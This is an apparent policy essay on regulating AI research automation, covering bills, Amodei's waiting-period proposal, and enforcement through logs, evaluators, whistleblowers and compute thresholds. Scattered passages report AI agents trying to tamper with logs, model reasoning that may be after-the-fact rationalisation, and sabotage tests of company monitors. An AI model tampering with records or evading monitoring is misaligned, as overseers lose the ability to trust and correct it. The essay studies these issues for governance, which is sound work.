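In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. The government would license auditing firms instead of AI models, and frontier developers would have to hire one of these firms for regular audits. The auditors would judge whether a company was doing enough to prevent catastrophes and recommend changes. Transformer interpreted the draft as unable to force companies to follow these recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said that the version the representatives introduced would.

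If the aide was right, an auditor could tell a developer to stop using a model to work on its successor, even though the draft, as Transformer described it, had no specific rule against this. But the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI "development" for three years, while allowing those on "deployment". It would probably have blocked a state ban on automating AI research, because such a ban would regulate development. Transformer expected House Democrats to oppose the draft and reported that Republican leaders were sceptical.

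### Preparing to slow down

Many people inside the AI companies have asked for something less than a ban. More than 1,300 employees, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a July statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the House office of Whitesides, a sponsor of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government track AI self-improvement, the statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to control its speed deliberately. Someone could sign to support developing the means to slow down without wanting to slow down yet.

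In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues describe what pacing might involve. They would start by specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Developers could still use AI systems to improve other AI systems.

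Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks. They therefore want policies that have only small drawbacks even if automated research and its dangers never arrive, and that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A temporary ban on fully autonomous RSI would easily meet the first condition today. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would not, because companies would lose their next models whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming.

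This approach resembles Chan and colleagues' advice to prepare limits in advance, and it depends on having the thresholds ready in time. It also faces the problem, raised by Field and colleagues' participants, that an easily measured threshold may miss the danger. An incentive also leaves the final choice to the company, and the companies with the most to gain from automated research would be the hardest to persuade.

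### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he published a more specific plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

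His outline for legislation has five parts:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit would prevent full RSI, which Amodei describes as models building their successors without human intervention or understanding.
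5. Thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outrun the protections around them.

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. InfoCom adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed every rule, and that states could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models until "perhaps 60 to 90 days" had passed, and a qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full. In it, Amodei objects to treating recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something a company either does or doesn't do. Companies have used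 models for years to write code that filters data, and he thinks a model may be able to build its successor alone in the near future. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between the two.

A wait is much easier to define than the earlier bans. Nobody has to decide whether a contribution was major, as under ControlAI's rule, or whether a click counts as human assistance, as under the Beijing red line. Under the speed limit, a new model can't suggest any training code on day 20 but can write all of it on day 100. By then it could also choose the next training recipe and start the run by itself. The wait slows the loop but doesn't keep people in it, so preventing full RSI would depend on the other four parts of the plan.

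The wait would, however, give people time to study a model before developers use it to improve others. METR's review of Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. That review covered a whole company, so tests of one model might take less time, though testers looking for hidden goals would probably want more.

Jeremy Howard's June 2026 proposal has the same basic idea, but only the company with the top-ranked model would give up using it for frontier research. A company that stayed ahead for a year would be bound for that year, far longer than under Amodei's plan. Amodei's wait would apply to every company near the frontier. He writes that the model "cannot be used" to improve future frontier models, which seems to include use by a rival that buys access to it, whereas Howard's rule would allow the rival to use it this way.

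Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it keeps the model out of research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days. Safety and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported Amodei saying the delay could grow over time.

The exemption is sensible, since people want the best tools for protecting the new model. It also permits a lot, because much safety work makes models more useful, including the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. The word "aimed" makes Anthropic's promise depend on the researcher's purpose, so a tool built with the new model for security testing might speed up the next training run without breaking the promise.

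Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A release pause does not slow AI research automation, because the company can still use the unreleased models itself.

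### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose a developer needs c days to build a new model with the help of its best existing one, and then has to wait w days before the new model may help in turn. If no useful work happens during the wait, the number of generations it completes in a year is

$$G = \frac{365}{c+w}$$

The table gives G for four build times. A build time of 120 days is roughly realistic now, because a large training run takes three months or more. The shorter times are guesses about what heavily automated research might achieve.

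| Days to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 24.3 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

A waiting period slows fast developers more than slow ones. A 90-day wait cuts a developer's yearly generations by 43% if each takes 120 days to build, and by 75% if each takes 30. However short the build time becomes, a 90-day wait limits the developer to about four generations a year (365/90). A 60-day wait limits it to about six, and Anthropic's 14 days to about 26, which would hardly restrain anyone.

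The best argument for a waiting period is that it caps the number of cycles per year. The runaway growth that Ord analysed requires cycles whose length shrinks towards zero, which a fixed wait would prohibit. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. The wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, though, and four large steps a year might be as hard to handle as a dozen smaller ones.

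The formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that research stops during the wait. Amodei's rule would let the developer keep using its previous model. If that model does research 80% as fast as the new one, it completes 72 days' worth of a 120-day project during a 90-day wait, and the new model finishes the remaining 48. The generation takes 138 days instead of 210, so the developer completes 2.6 generations a year, not far below the 3.0 it would complete with no wait.

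With a 30-day project, the previous model could finish the next generation in about 38 days, before the wait was over, so the developer could train more than four new models a year. But a chain in which each model helps build the next would still be limited to about four links a year, because each link must include a full wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a much more detailed model of how AI progress might accelerate, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They give the same explanation, that research continues with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

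Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, his waiting period would produce a delay of about four months. Between the two results, each extra day of waiting adds nearly two days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a 90-day wait would produce a delay of about six months, and a full year's delay would require a wait of roughly half a year. An agency with the discretion that Amodei proposes could impose a wait that long. All these figures depend on one model of events that nobody has seen, so the reason for the small delay deserves more confidence than the number of days.

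### Ways around the wait

A waiting period applies to new models, so developers can still improve the ones they already have by fine-tuning them, giving them better tools or making them cheaper to run. Suppose an older model that may lawfully do any kind of work helps write software that lets it run on half the computing power. The developer can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, without training a new model that would trigger a waiting period. Late in the explosion that Chan and colleagues calculate, progress would outpace large training runs, so gains like this could matter most when people would most want to limit the speed of progress.

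A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Amodei's wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the index that Cunningham and colleagues used. If the law counted five points as significant, five such updates might add up to a significant increase without any of them triggering the wait. Drafters could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait, not with the last one the company trained.

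They would also need a good way to measure capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which usually means how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score generally indicates a better main training run. But later refinement can make a model much better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a law that relied on perplexity alone might miss those gains.

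Deciding when the waiting period starts is also difficult. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a copy from the last weeks of a three-month run may be nearly as good as the final version. If the period started only when training ended, a developer could use the unfinished model to work on the next generation until then. A rule that covered every saved copy would prevent this, but the company would have to keep track of all of them.

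### Critics on both sides

Critics who want stronger rules think a wait of 60 to 90 days is far too short and 14 days almost nothing. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei offering to slow to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading the new essay, Häggström thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He generously assumes that current models are six more generations away from one that nobody can stop, and that all progress halts during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then delay that model by 84 days.

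On the same assumptions, Amodei's longer waits would add 360 to 540 days, about the year or so he wants. Most of the disagreement over the length of the delay is therefore about whether research stops while the new model sits idle. If a law made developers stop all AI-assisted work on the next model during the wait, the longer estimate would be more accurate, though human researchers would still make some progress. Companies would also object much more strongly to such a law.

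Häggström also thinks that Anthropic should adopt the longer waits even without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. That follows if one shares his view of the danger, but Amodei doesn't, and thinks that leaving the lead to others would make things worse.

In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, said the waiting periods were "too fast" and that the policies would let companies get dangerously close to full RSI. "Nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating", he added. Yoon is probably right about the wait, because much research can continue during it. He may be too harsh on the plan as a whole, since thresholds that block training could stop an acceleration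 if legislators set them low enough.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection applies most strongly to licences, including those that would follow the bans proposed by Khanna and by Sanders and Casar, because a licence is a form of approval. It applies less to a fixed waiting period, which ends without anyone having to declare the model safe. The agency's power to lengthen the wait would again require it to judge individual models, but those judgments could only add to the delay.

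Opponents of regulation say the plan gives officials too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never explains who would control the regulators with the power to shut it down. He also expects the big companies to write the rules and shut out competitors.

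The wait itself might do the opposite, because a company behind the frontier could train a model that wasn't significantly better than the leader's and use it at once, while the leader had to wait to use its own. Le Pogam's worry applies better to licences, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue. Westover and Sheffield have a similar worry about "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

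Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy organisation, praised the essay but said that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. He wrote that the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. The essay instead proposes federal rules that serve as a minimum and a government that can block training in advance. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. He suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it, which would give the company an easy way to prove him wrong.

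## Detecting and punishing violations

A ban or a waiting period works only if outsiders can find out when a developer breaks it. Suppose a law forbids AI systems from designing and running training experiments without human direction. Over two weeks, agents at a frontier developer plan and run a hundred experiments and find a better way to train a model. An engineer approves the result without reading much of it, and the company uses the new method for its next model.

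The regulator would need a reason to investigate. It would then have to prove that AI agents designed the experiments, that the purpose was to improve an AI system, and that no person directed the work in the sense the law requires. It would also need a penalty large enough to matter to the company.

### Conduct inside the company

When a company sells a model, customers report faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. A model that only employees use gets none of this scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions. Some companies use "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to change code and launch training runs. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors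 at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

The use of AI to improve other AI systems is hard to recognise, because an agent trying out training settings looks much like one fixing the company's billing system. The purpose of the work is even harder to determine, and a rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on it.

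### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research. Chan and his colleagues think four are promising for confidential reports to governments. These are the role of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, the division of computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to compute.

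The share of spending that goes to research compute is the easiest measure to calculate, but also the easiest to misread. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If it spends another $10 billion on one training run, the share rises to 90%, even though no AI agent has replaced a human worker.

A survey of high-stakes decisions would measure something closer to what a ban would forbid. Whenever managers approved a major training run, they would record whether AI had drawn up the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. An honest answer about the hundred experiments would nearly settle the case. But Chan and colleagues think researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and a legal penalty would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

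They also suggest that companies list which actions their agents may take without human approval. Companies that use agents have to decide this anyway, so producing the list would take fairly little extra work. A list that allowed agents to launch training runs on their own would be strong evidence against a company. A stricter list would be weak evidence in its favour, because managers might grant exceptions freely or, like the engineer in the example, approve actions without looking at them.

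Most of these measures record automation only after it has happened. A worse problem is that they might barely detect a violation of the narrowest ban, which covers only fully autonomous RSI. AI might do nearly all the research while one human task, such as choosing its direction, still limits the pace. If AI then took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly moved.

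Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some metrics voluntarily. According to Anthropic's figures, as reported by Bodkin and colleagues, AI has at least a collaborating role in more than 90% of the company's research work. Neither company has proposed a threshold at which its metrics would trigger limits, so a regulator would not know whether 90% was too high. In a September paper, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider standardised reporting, including on how companies oversee their research agents and how they decide to use them more widely. They find that current mandatory reports either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what to measure.

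### Logs of agents' work

Agents can leave much better records than people do. A company can save every command an agent runs, every message it sends and often its intermediate reasoning, and can monitor it continuously, which no employee would accept. For the hundred experiments, the logs might show what the engineer asked for, what the agents decided themselves and whether anyone opened the results before approving them. These logs are probably the best evidence a regulator could get, and in one respect they make this kind of ban easier to enforce than a rule about what human researchers may think about.

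The company holds the logs, however, so the law would need to require it to keep them. Kwon and Casper list auditable records of system changes, evaluations and incidents as one option for lawmakers. The agents might also tamper with the logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do during the Hugging Face attack. Even an intact log can be misleading, because a model's written reasoning may be a rationalisation it produced afterwards.

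A regulator could test how well a company's monitoring works. Chan and colleagues describe an exercise in which a company instructs a model to sabotage research in a sandbox that copies its real systems, then counts how often its safeguards catch the attempt. The catch rate may not hold for kinds of sabotage that the testers didn't think of. The exercise is also little help in judging whether the company would detect breaches of a ban, because obedient agents doing forbidden research would not set off an alarm designed to catch sabotage.

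Most finished code will mix human and AI work, so investigators would also need labels showing which parts each produced. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has proposed a standard for such labels. The labels would help establish who wrote a training script, but they wouldn't reveal that an agent supplied an idea if an engineer typed in the code.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could read the logs, compare the permission list with what agents do, and question the engineer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

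The terms were unsettled when the promises were made. A CNBC report from October, which Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), said nobody had yet decided who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. Whom they report to matters most for enforcement, because an evaluator who reports only to the company, under a confidentiality agreement, could see a violation and be unable to tell the regulator. METR's review of Anthropic had a milder version of this problem, since the company could remove non-public evidence from the published report.

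A dispute over contact with evaluators has already arisen at OpenAI. The company dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding assessors.

Access can also be too shallow. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, requires access to AI systems, data and documentation. Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who did the work. An evaluator could meet the standard, test the new model thoroughly and still not learn that agents had designed its training recipe. A more demanding scheme from Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance, and the top three call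 for staff interviews and months of deep access. That would probably let auditors find the hundred experiments, if they knew to look for them. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Whistleblowers

Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer who works on training code might fall outside the protected group, even though they would be well placed to notice if nobody read what the agents produce.

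To report a violation, employees also have to recognise it and accept some risk to their careers. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the autumn dismissals, the dismissals can't have made employees more willing to report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Stronger protection may be politically possible. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs, though not clear ones, that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports could win enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

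Automation makes insider reports a weaker source of evidence. A hundred experiments run by a human team would have a dozen or so potential witnesses, but when agents run them and one engineer approves the result, that engineer may be the only witness and has the most to lose from reporting a violation.

### Workload records and the compute threshold

Data centres keep records of which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long, and AI companies probably track this closely because compute is expensive. Chan and colleagues propose that software sort these jobs into categories such as large training runs, experiments, internal work by agents and customer service. If internal agents' use of compute grew relative to customers' use, this would suggest that automation was increasing.

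A shift in a company's computing power from serving customers to research wouldn't prove a violation. The split also changes when customers use the product less or when a model needs less computing power to run, and companies may classify the same job differently. A job record doesn't show who wrote the program or who decided to run it. Secrecy would also hinder governments, because in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the compute used for their main training runs.

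Lawmakers could try to avoid these difficulties by regulating training compute, which is at least a number, as ControlAI's licence does above 10^25 operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses 10^26, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Now suppose each of the hundred experiments uses 10^23 operations:

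$$100 \times 10^{23} = 10^{25}$$

AI agents could run 100 experiments that each use 1% of the computation that would require a licence under ControlAI's proposal. Only the total would reach the threshold. A data centre performing 10^19 operations per second could finish one experiment in under three hours and all 100 in about 12 days. Under the Senate bill, agents could run a thousand such experiments before their total reached the threshold. Each experiment trains a separate small model that researchers may throw away, so the work might never produce a covered model.

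The agents' own work adds nothing to a training total, whether the company runs one agent or millions. When an agent plans an experiment, writes the code and reads the results, a computer is running a finished model without adjusting its numbers, which is inference rather than training.

Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would catch many smaller developers, and the agents could still avoid it by running experiments of 10^22. Adding up the compute from all of a company's experiments would stop it from splitting the work into small pieces, but the total would include experiments that people designed. Kwon and Casper mention another option, a limit on cumulative inference compute, which would be harder to evade but might not track the risk very well. It would cover the agents, but it would treat those working on the billing system the same as those working on the next model.

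A threshold is more useful for deciding which companies to regulate. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, the ban could apply to all its AI research, including the smallest experiments. This would solve the splitting problem at the companies that matter most, but it would not cover any group that had never trained a large model.

### Progress outside large data centres

That omission again raises an objection from the 2024 dispute over *A Narrow Path*, that monitoring large data centres can't stop algorithmic progress. The hundred experiments support the objection, because each was far too small to attract attention. A group with a modest cluster could run some of them, and a good idea can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs.

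The best reply to the objection that a ban can't stop every new idea is that it only needs to stop a fast loop in which huge numbers of capable agents improve their own successors. Such a loop needs a lot of compute. The agents need chips to run on and to use for experiments, and the improved model eventually has to be trained at full scale. Even if the ideas came from elsewhere, large data centres would be hard to do without.

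The strength of this reply depends on whether small experiments reveal what works in large models, which Chan and colleagues consider an open question. Their March paper cites a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Researchers who ran only the smaller test would have picked the right design but underestimated its advantage about fourfold. Even the larger test used about three million times less compute than one of the 10^23-operation experiments. This is one example, but it suggests that researchers can learn a good deal without a large data centre, though they would miss ideas that help only at scale.

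The number of agents is also a problem for the reply. A thousandth of the compute behind the estimate of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI would still support 20,000, a large research staff. These agents would have very little compute for experiments, because the experiments would have to run on the same chips as the agents. Running them would also require a model as good as the best ones, which its developer could refuse to supply for this purpose.

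The reply therefore seems persuasive about a runaway at the largest companies over the next few years, but it is a much weaker defence of ControlAI's 20-year period. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^23 in a little over four years, and a regulator would have to watch smaller and smaller facilities.

### What current law reaches

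None of the current laws that Kwon and Casper examined forbids AI research automation. They mostly require companies to assess and report risks, and some of the laws cover internal use. The table follows their January 2026 analysis. New York finalised its RAISE Act later, so details may have changed. The Act does not take effect until January 2027.

| Law or bill | Reach inside the company | What the government gets | Main gap |
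|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | No register of developers and no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same duties, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a filing from each large developer every two years | No whistleblower protection and no independent check |
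| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covers a company's own use of AI for commercial research | A high-level safety framework; reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Developers must supply code, data and model weights on request | Whatever the Department of Energy knows to ask for | The ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody |

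The two state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The company in the example could argue that two weeks of experiments were not extensive, and a regulator would have no numerical threshold to cite. The quarterly summary might not help either. It covers the risk of catastrophe, so the company could describe that risk as low without mentioning who designed the experiments. If the agents did only what they were allowed to do, there would probably be no incident to report.

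European law formally has a wider reach. It applies to AI that a company puts into service "for own use", and its exemption for systems built solely for scientific research shouldn't cover work on a commercial model. The voluntary code of practice also requires signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. But if a company only uses a model internally, European officials would mainly see a general description of its safety process.

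Internal models also change too often for periodic checks. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but each change was small, and the company decides which changes are important enough to disclose. Drafters could address this by requiring a new assessment when a model gains a specified ability or begins a specified kind of work, such as launching training runs.

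Under the Senate bill, officials could demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that it had a model above the threshold, and the company might be the only one that knows. New York's filing requirement partly solves this problem by identifying the developers, but not which internal models they have.

The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft of the federal bill could override three state laws on frontier developers. The newer bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would leave stronger state laws in place. In February, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* described American policy on automated research as resting mainly on "faith in the frontier labs", but opposed safety standards at that point because of doubts that policymakers could design good ones.

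### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

One pending federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, deals specifically with measuring the automation of AI research. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in late August 2026. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" about how fast companies were handing AI research over to machines.

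The bill works through existing agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to voluntary government testing before release. The tester is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

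Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST could sign an agreement to test a developer's model only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build it. The disclosure could include any metrics the company already kept, an estimate of how much AI work humans had not reviewed, and the method used to make that estimate. The tests would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously, and NIST would track trends in this ability across the industry.

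The bill contains no penalties and does not forbid any research. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* cites Harrigan's office as saying that participation would stay voluntary and that companies would face no new mandates. The bill restricts NIST instead. If a developer rejected the disclosure terms, NIST could not agree to test its model before release, and the government would know less than it does now. The bill would not cover models that companies never submitted for testing.

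Even so, the estimate of unreviewed work could be valuable in an enforcement case. If a company told NIST that people had reviewed nearly everything, investigators could later compare that specific claim with the logs or an employee's account. Without such a claim, they would have little to contradict.

NIST's centre is not well prepared for this job. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. It has some of Washington's strongest technical talent, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

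PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as H.R. 10180. As of September, Harrigan was its only cosponsor and the House had not voted on it. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### From proof to penalty

Kwon and Casper list several possible sanctions for proven violations, including fines scaled to revenue, a block on releasing models until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent how the company uses its systems. The ban proposals in Congress would add criminal penalties.

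A fine has to make up for the chance that nobody notices. If a company expects to gain G by breaking the law, and the regulator catches it with probability p, a fine F removes the profit only when

$$pF > G$$

Deterring a violation worth $2 billion with a one-in-ten chance of detection would require a fine of more than $20 billion. Raising the chance to one in two would lower that threshold to $4 billion. Better logs and inspectors may therefore deter more violations than harsher penalties, which legislators may be reluctant to write and courts reluctant to impose.

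Blocking the release of the new model could hurt the company more than a fine. But the regulator would have to find out which models were trained with the unlawful recipe, and the company could still use them internally unless the order covered that. ControlAI's proposed regulator could delete a violator's AI systems, but the company would keep what it had learned. An engineer who remembered the best settings could type them into the next training program by hand, and most versions of the ban would treat this as lawful human work.

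A rule that holds executives personally liable only for knowing misrepresentation could reward those who never ask where a training recipe came from. Drafters could instead require the company to show who directed each important piece of research, and treat missing records or a failed comprehension audit as a violation. Shifting the burden of proof in this way would suit fines better than prison sentences, because criminal courts generally expect prosecutors to prove guilt. It would also give the company a reason to preserve its logs, but it would create a good deal of paperwork for honest teams.

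The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the most complete attempt to combine inspection with sanctions. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. NIST's centre could require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. Most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, enough time for 39 of the two-week rounds of experiments in the example.

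## Rival companies and rival states

A developer that obeys a ban on AI research automation works more slowly than one that ignores it, so opponents argue that a ban would give the lead to whoever is least willing to comply. This objection is stronger when no single authority can bind all the competitors. Congress could bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no authority can bind both the United States and China.

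### Companies under one law

Without a law, a company has reason to automate its research even if its own staff think this is dangerous. Chan and colleagues expect automation to bring a major competitive edge, so a company that held back alone could fall behind and lose its influence over what happens next. Some people in the industry describe their own position this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

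A ban that binds every company removes most of this problem. A company that would prefer to keep people in charge of its research can do so without falling behind its domestic rivals, because they lose the same tool. Companies' relative positions would still shift somewhat, because a ban favours those with many good human researchers over those with many chips.

The law would also have to cover newcomers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) names four younger companies in the field, including Recursive, which works on nothing else. A ban that covered only developers of very large models could miss them. If enforcement were uneven, a company that expected its rivals to cheat undetected would have the same reason to automate as before. Chan and colleagues add that badly drafted powers could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

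### Conitzer's game

At an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, some attendees described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by making the selfish choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither made it. Others thought the label was wrong. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, attended the event and built a small model to find out when the label fits.

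Two players, which can be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). A player that starts it gains a benefit of 1, and the other player gains nothing from it. Every RSI process also causes each player expected damage r. If r is 3/4, the expected damage to each player is three quarters of the benefit to the one that started.

Conitzer considers two extremes. In one, the damage adds up, so two RSI processes lower each player's payoff by 2r. In the other, two processes are no more dangerous than one. This would be true if RSI either always ended in catastrophe or never did, and nobody knew which. The game is symmetrical, so the table shows only one player's payoffs.

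| Outcome | Damage adds up | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | Damage does not add up | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players start RSI | 1 − 2r | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | 1 − r | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | 1 − r | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1 − r | −1/2 |
| Only the other player starts | −r | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −r | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the damage adds up and r is 3/4. If the other player starts, starting gives −1/2 and holding back gives −3/4. If the other player holds back, starting gives 1/4 and holding back gives 0. Starting is better in both cases, so both players start and get −1/2 each, although they would each get 0 if both held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = 1/4 both players also start, but they each get 1/2, which is more than they would get if both held back. At r = 3/2 starting leaves a player worse off, so neither starts.

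When damage adds up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Many people who warn about RSI think r is much higher than 1. In this version of the game, they should expect a well-informed rival to hold back without any agreement.

The result is different if the damage is the same whether one player starts or both do. At r = 3/2, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back, because 0 is better than −1/2. But a player whose rival starts should start too, because −1/2 is better than −3/2. The danger exists either way, and starting at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate. Conitzer thinks this game is closer to the argument people sometimes give for starting RSI, that the other side will do it anyway.

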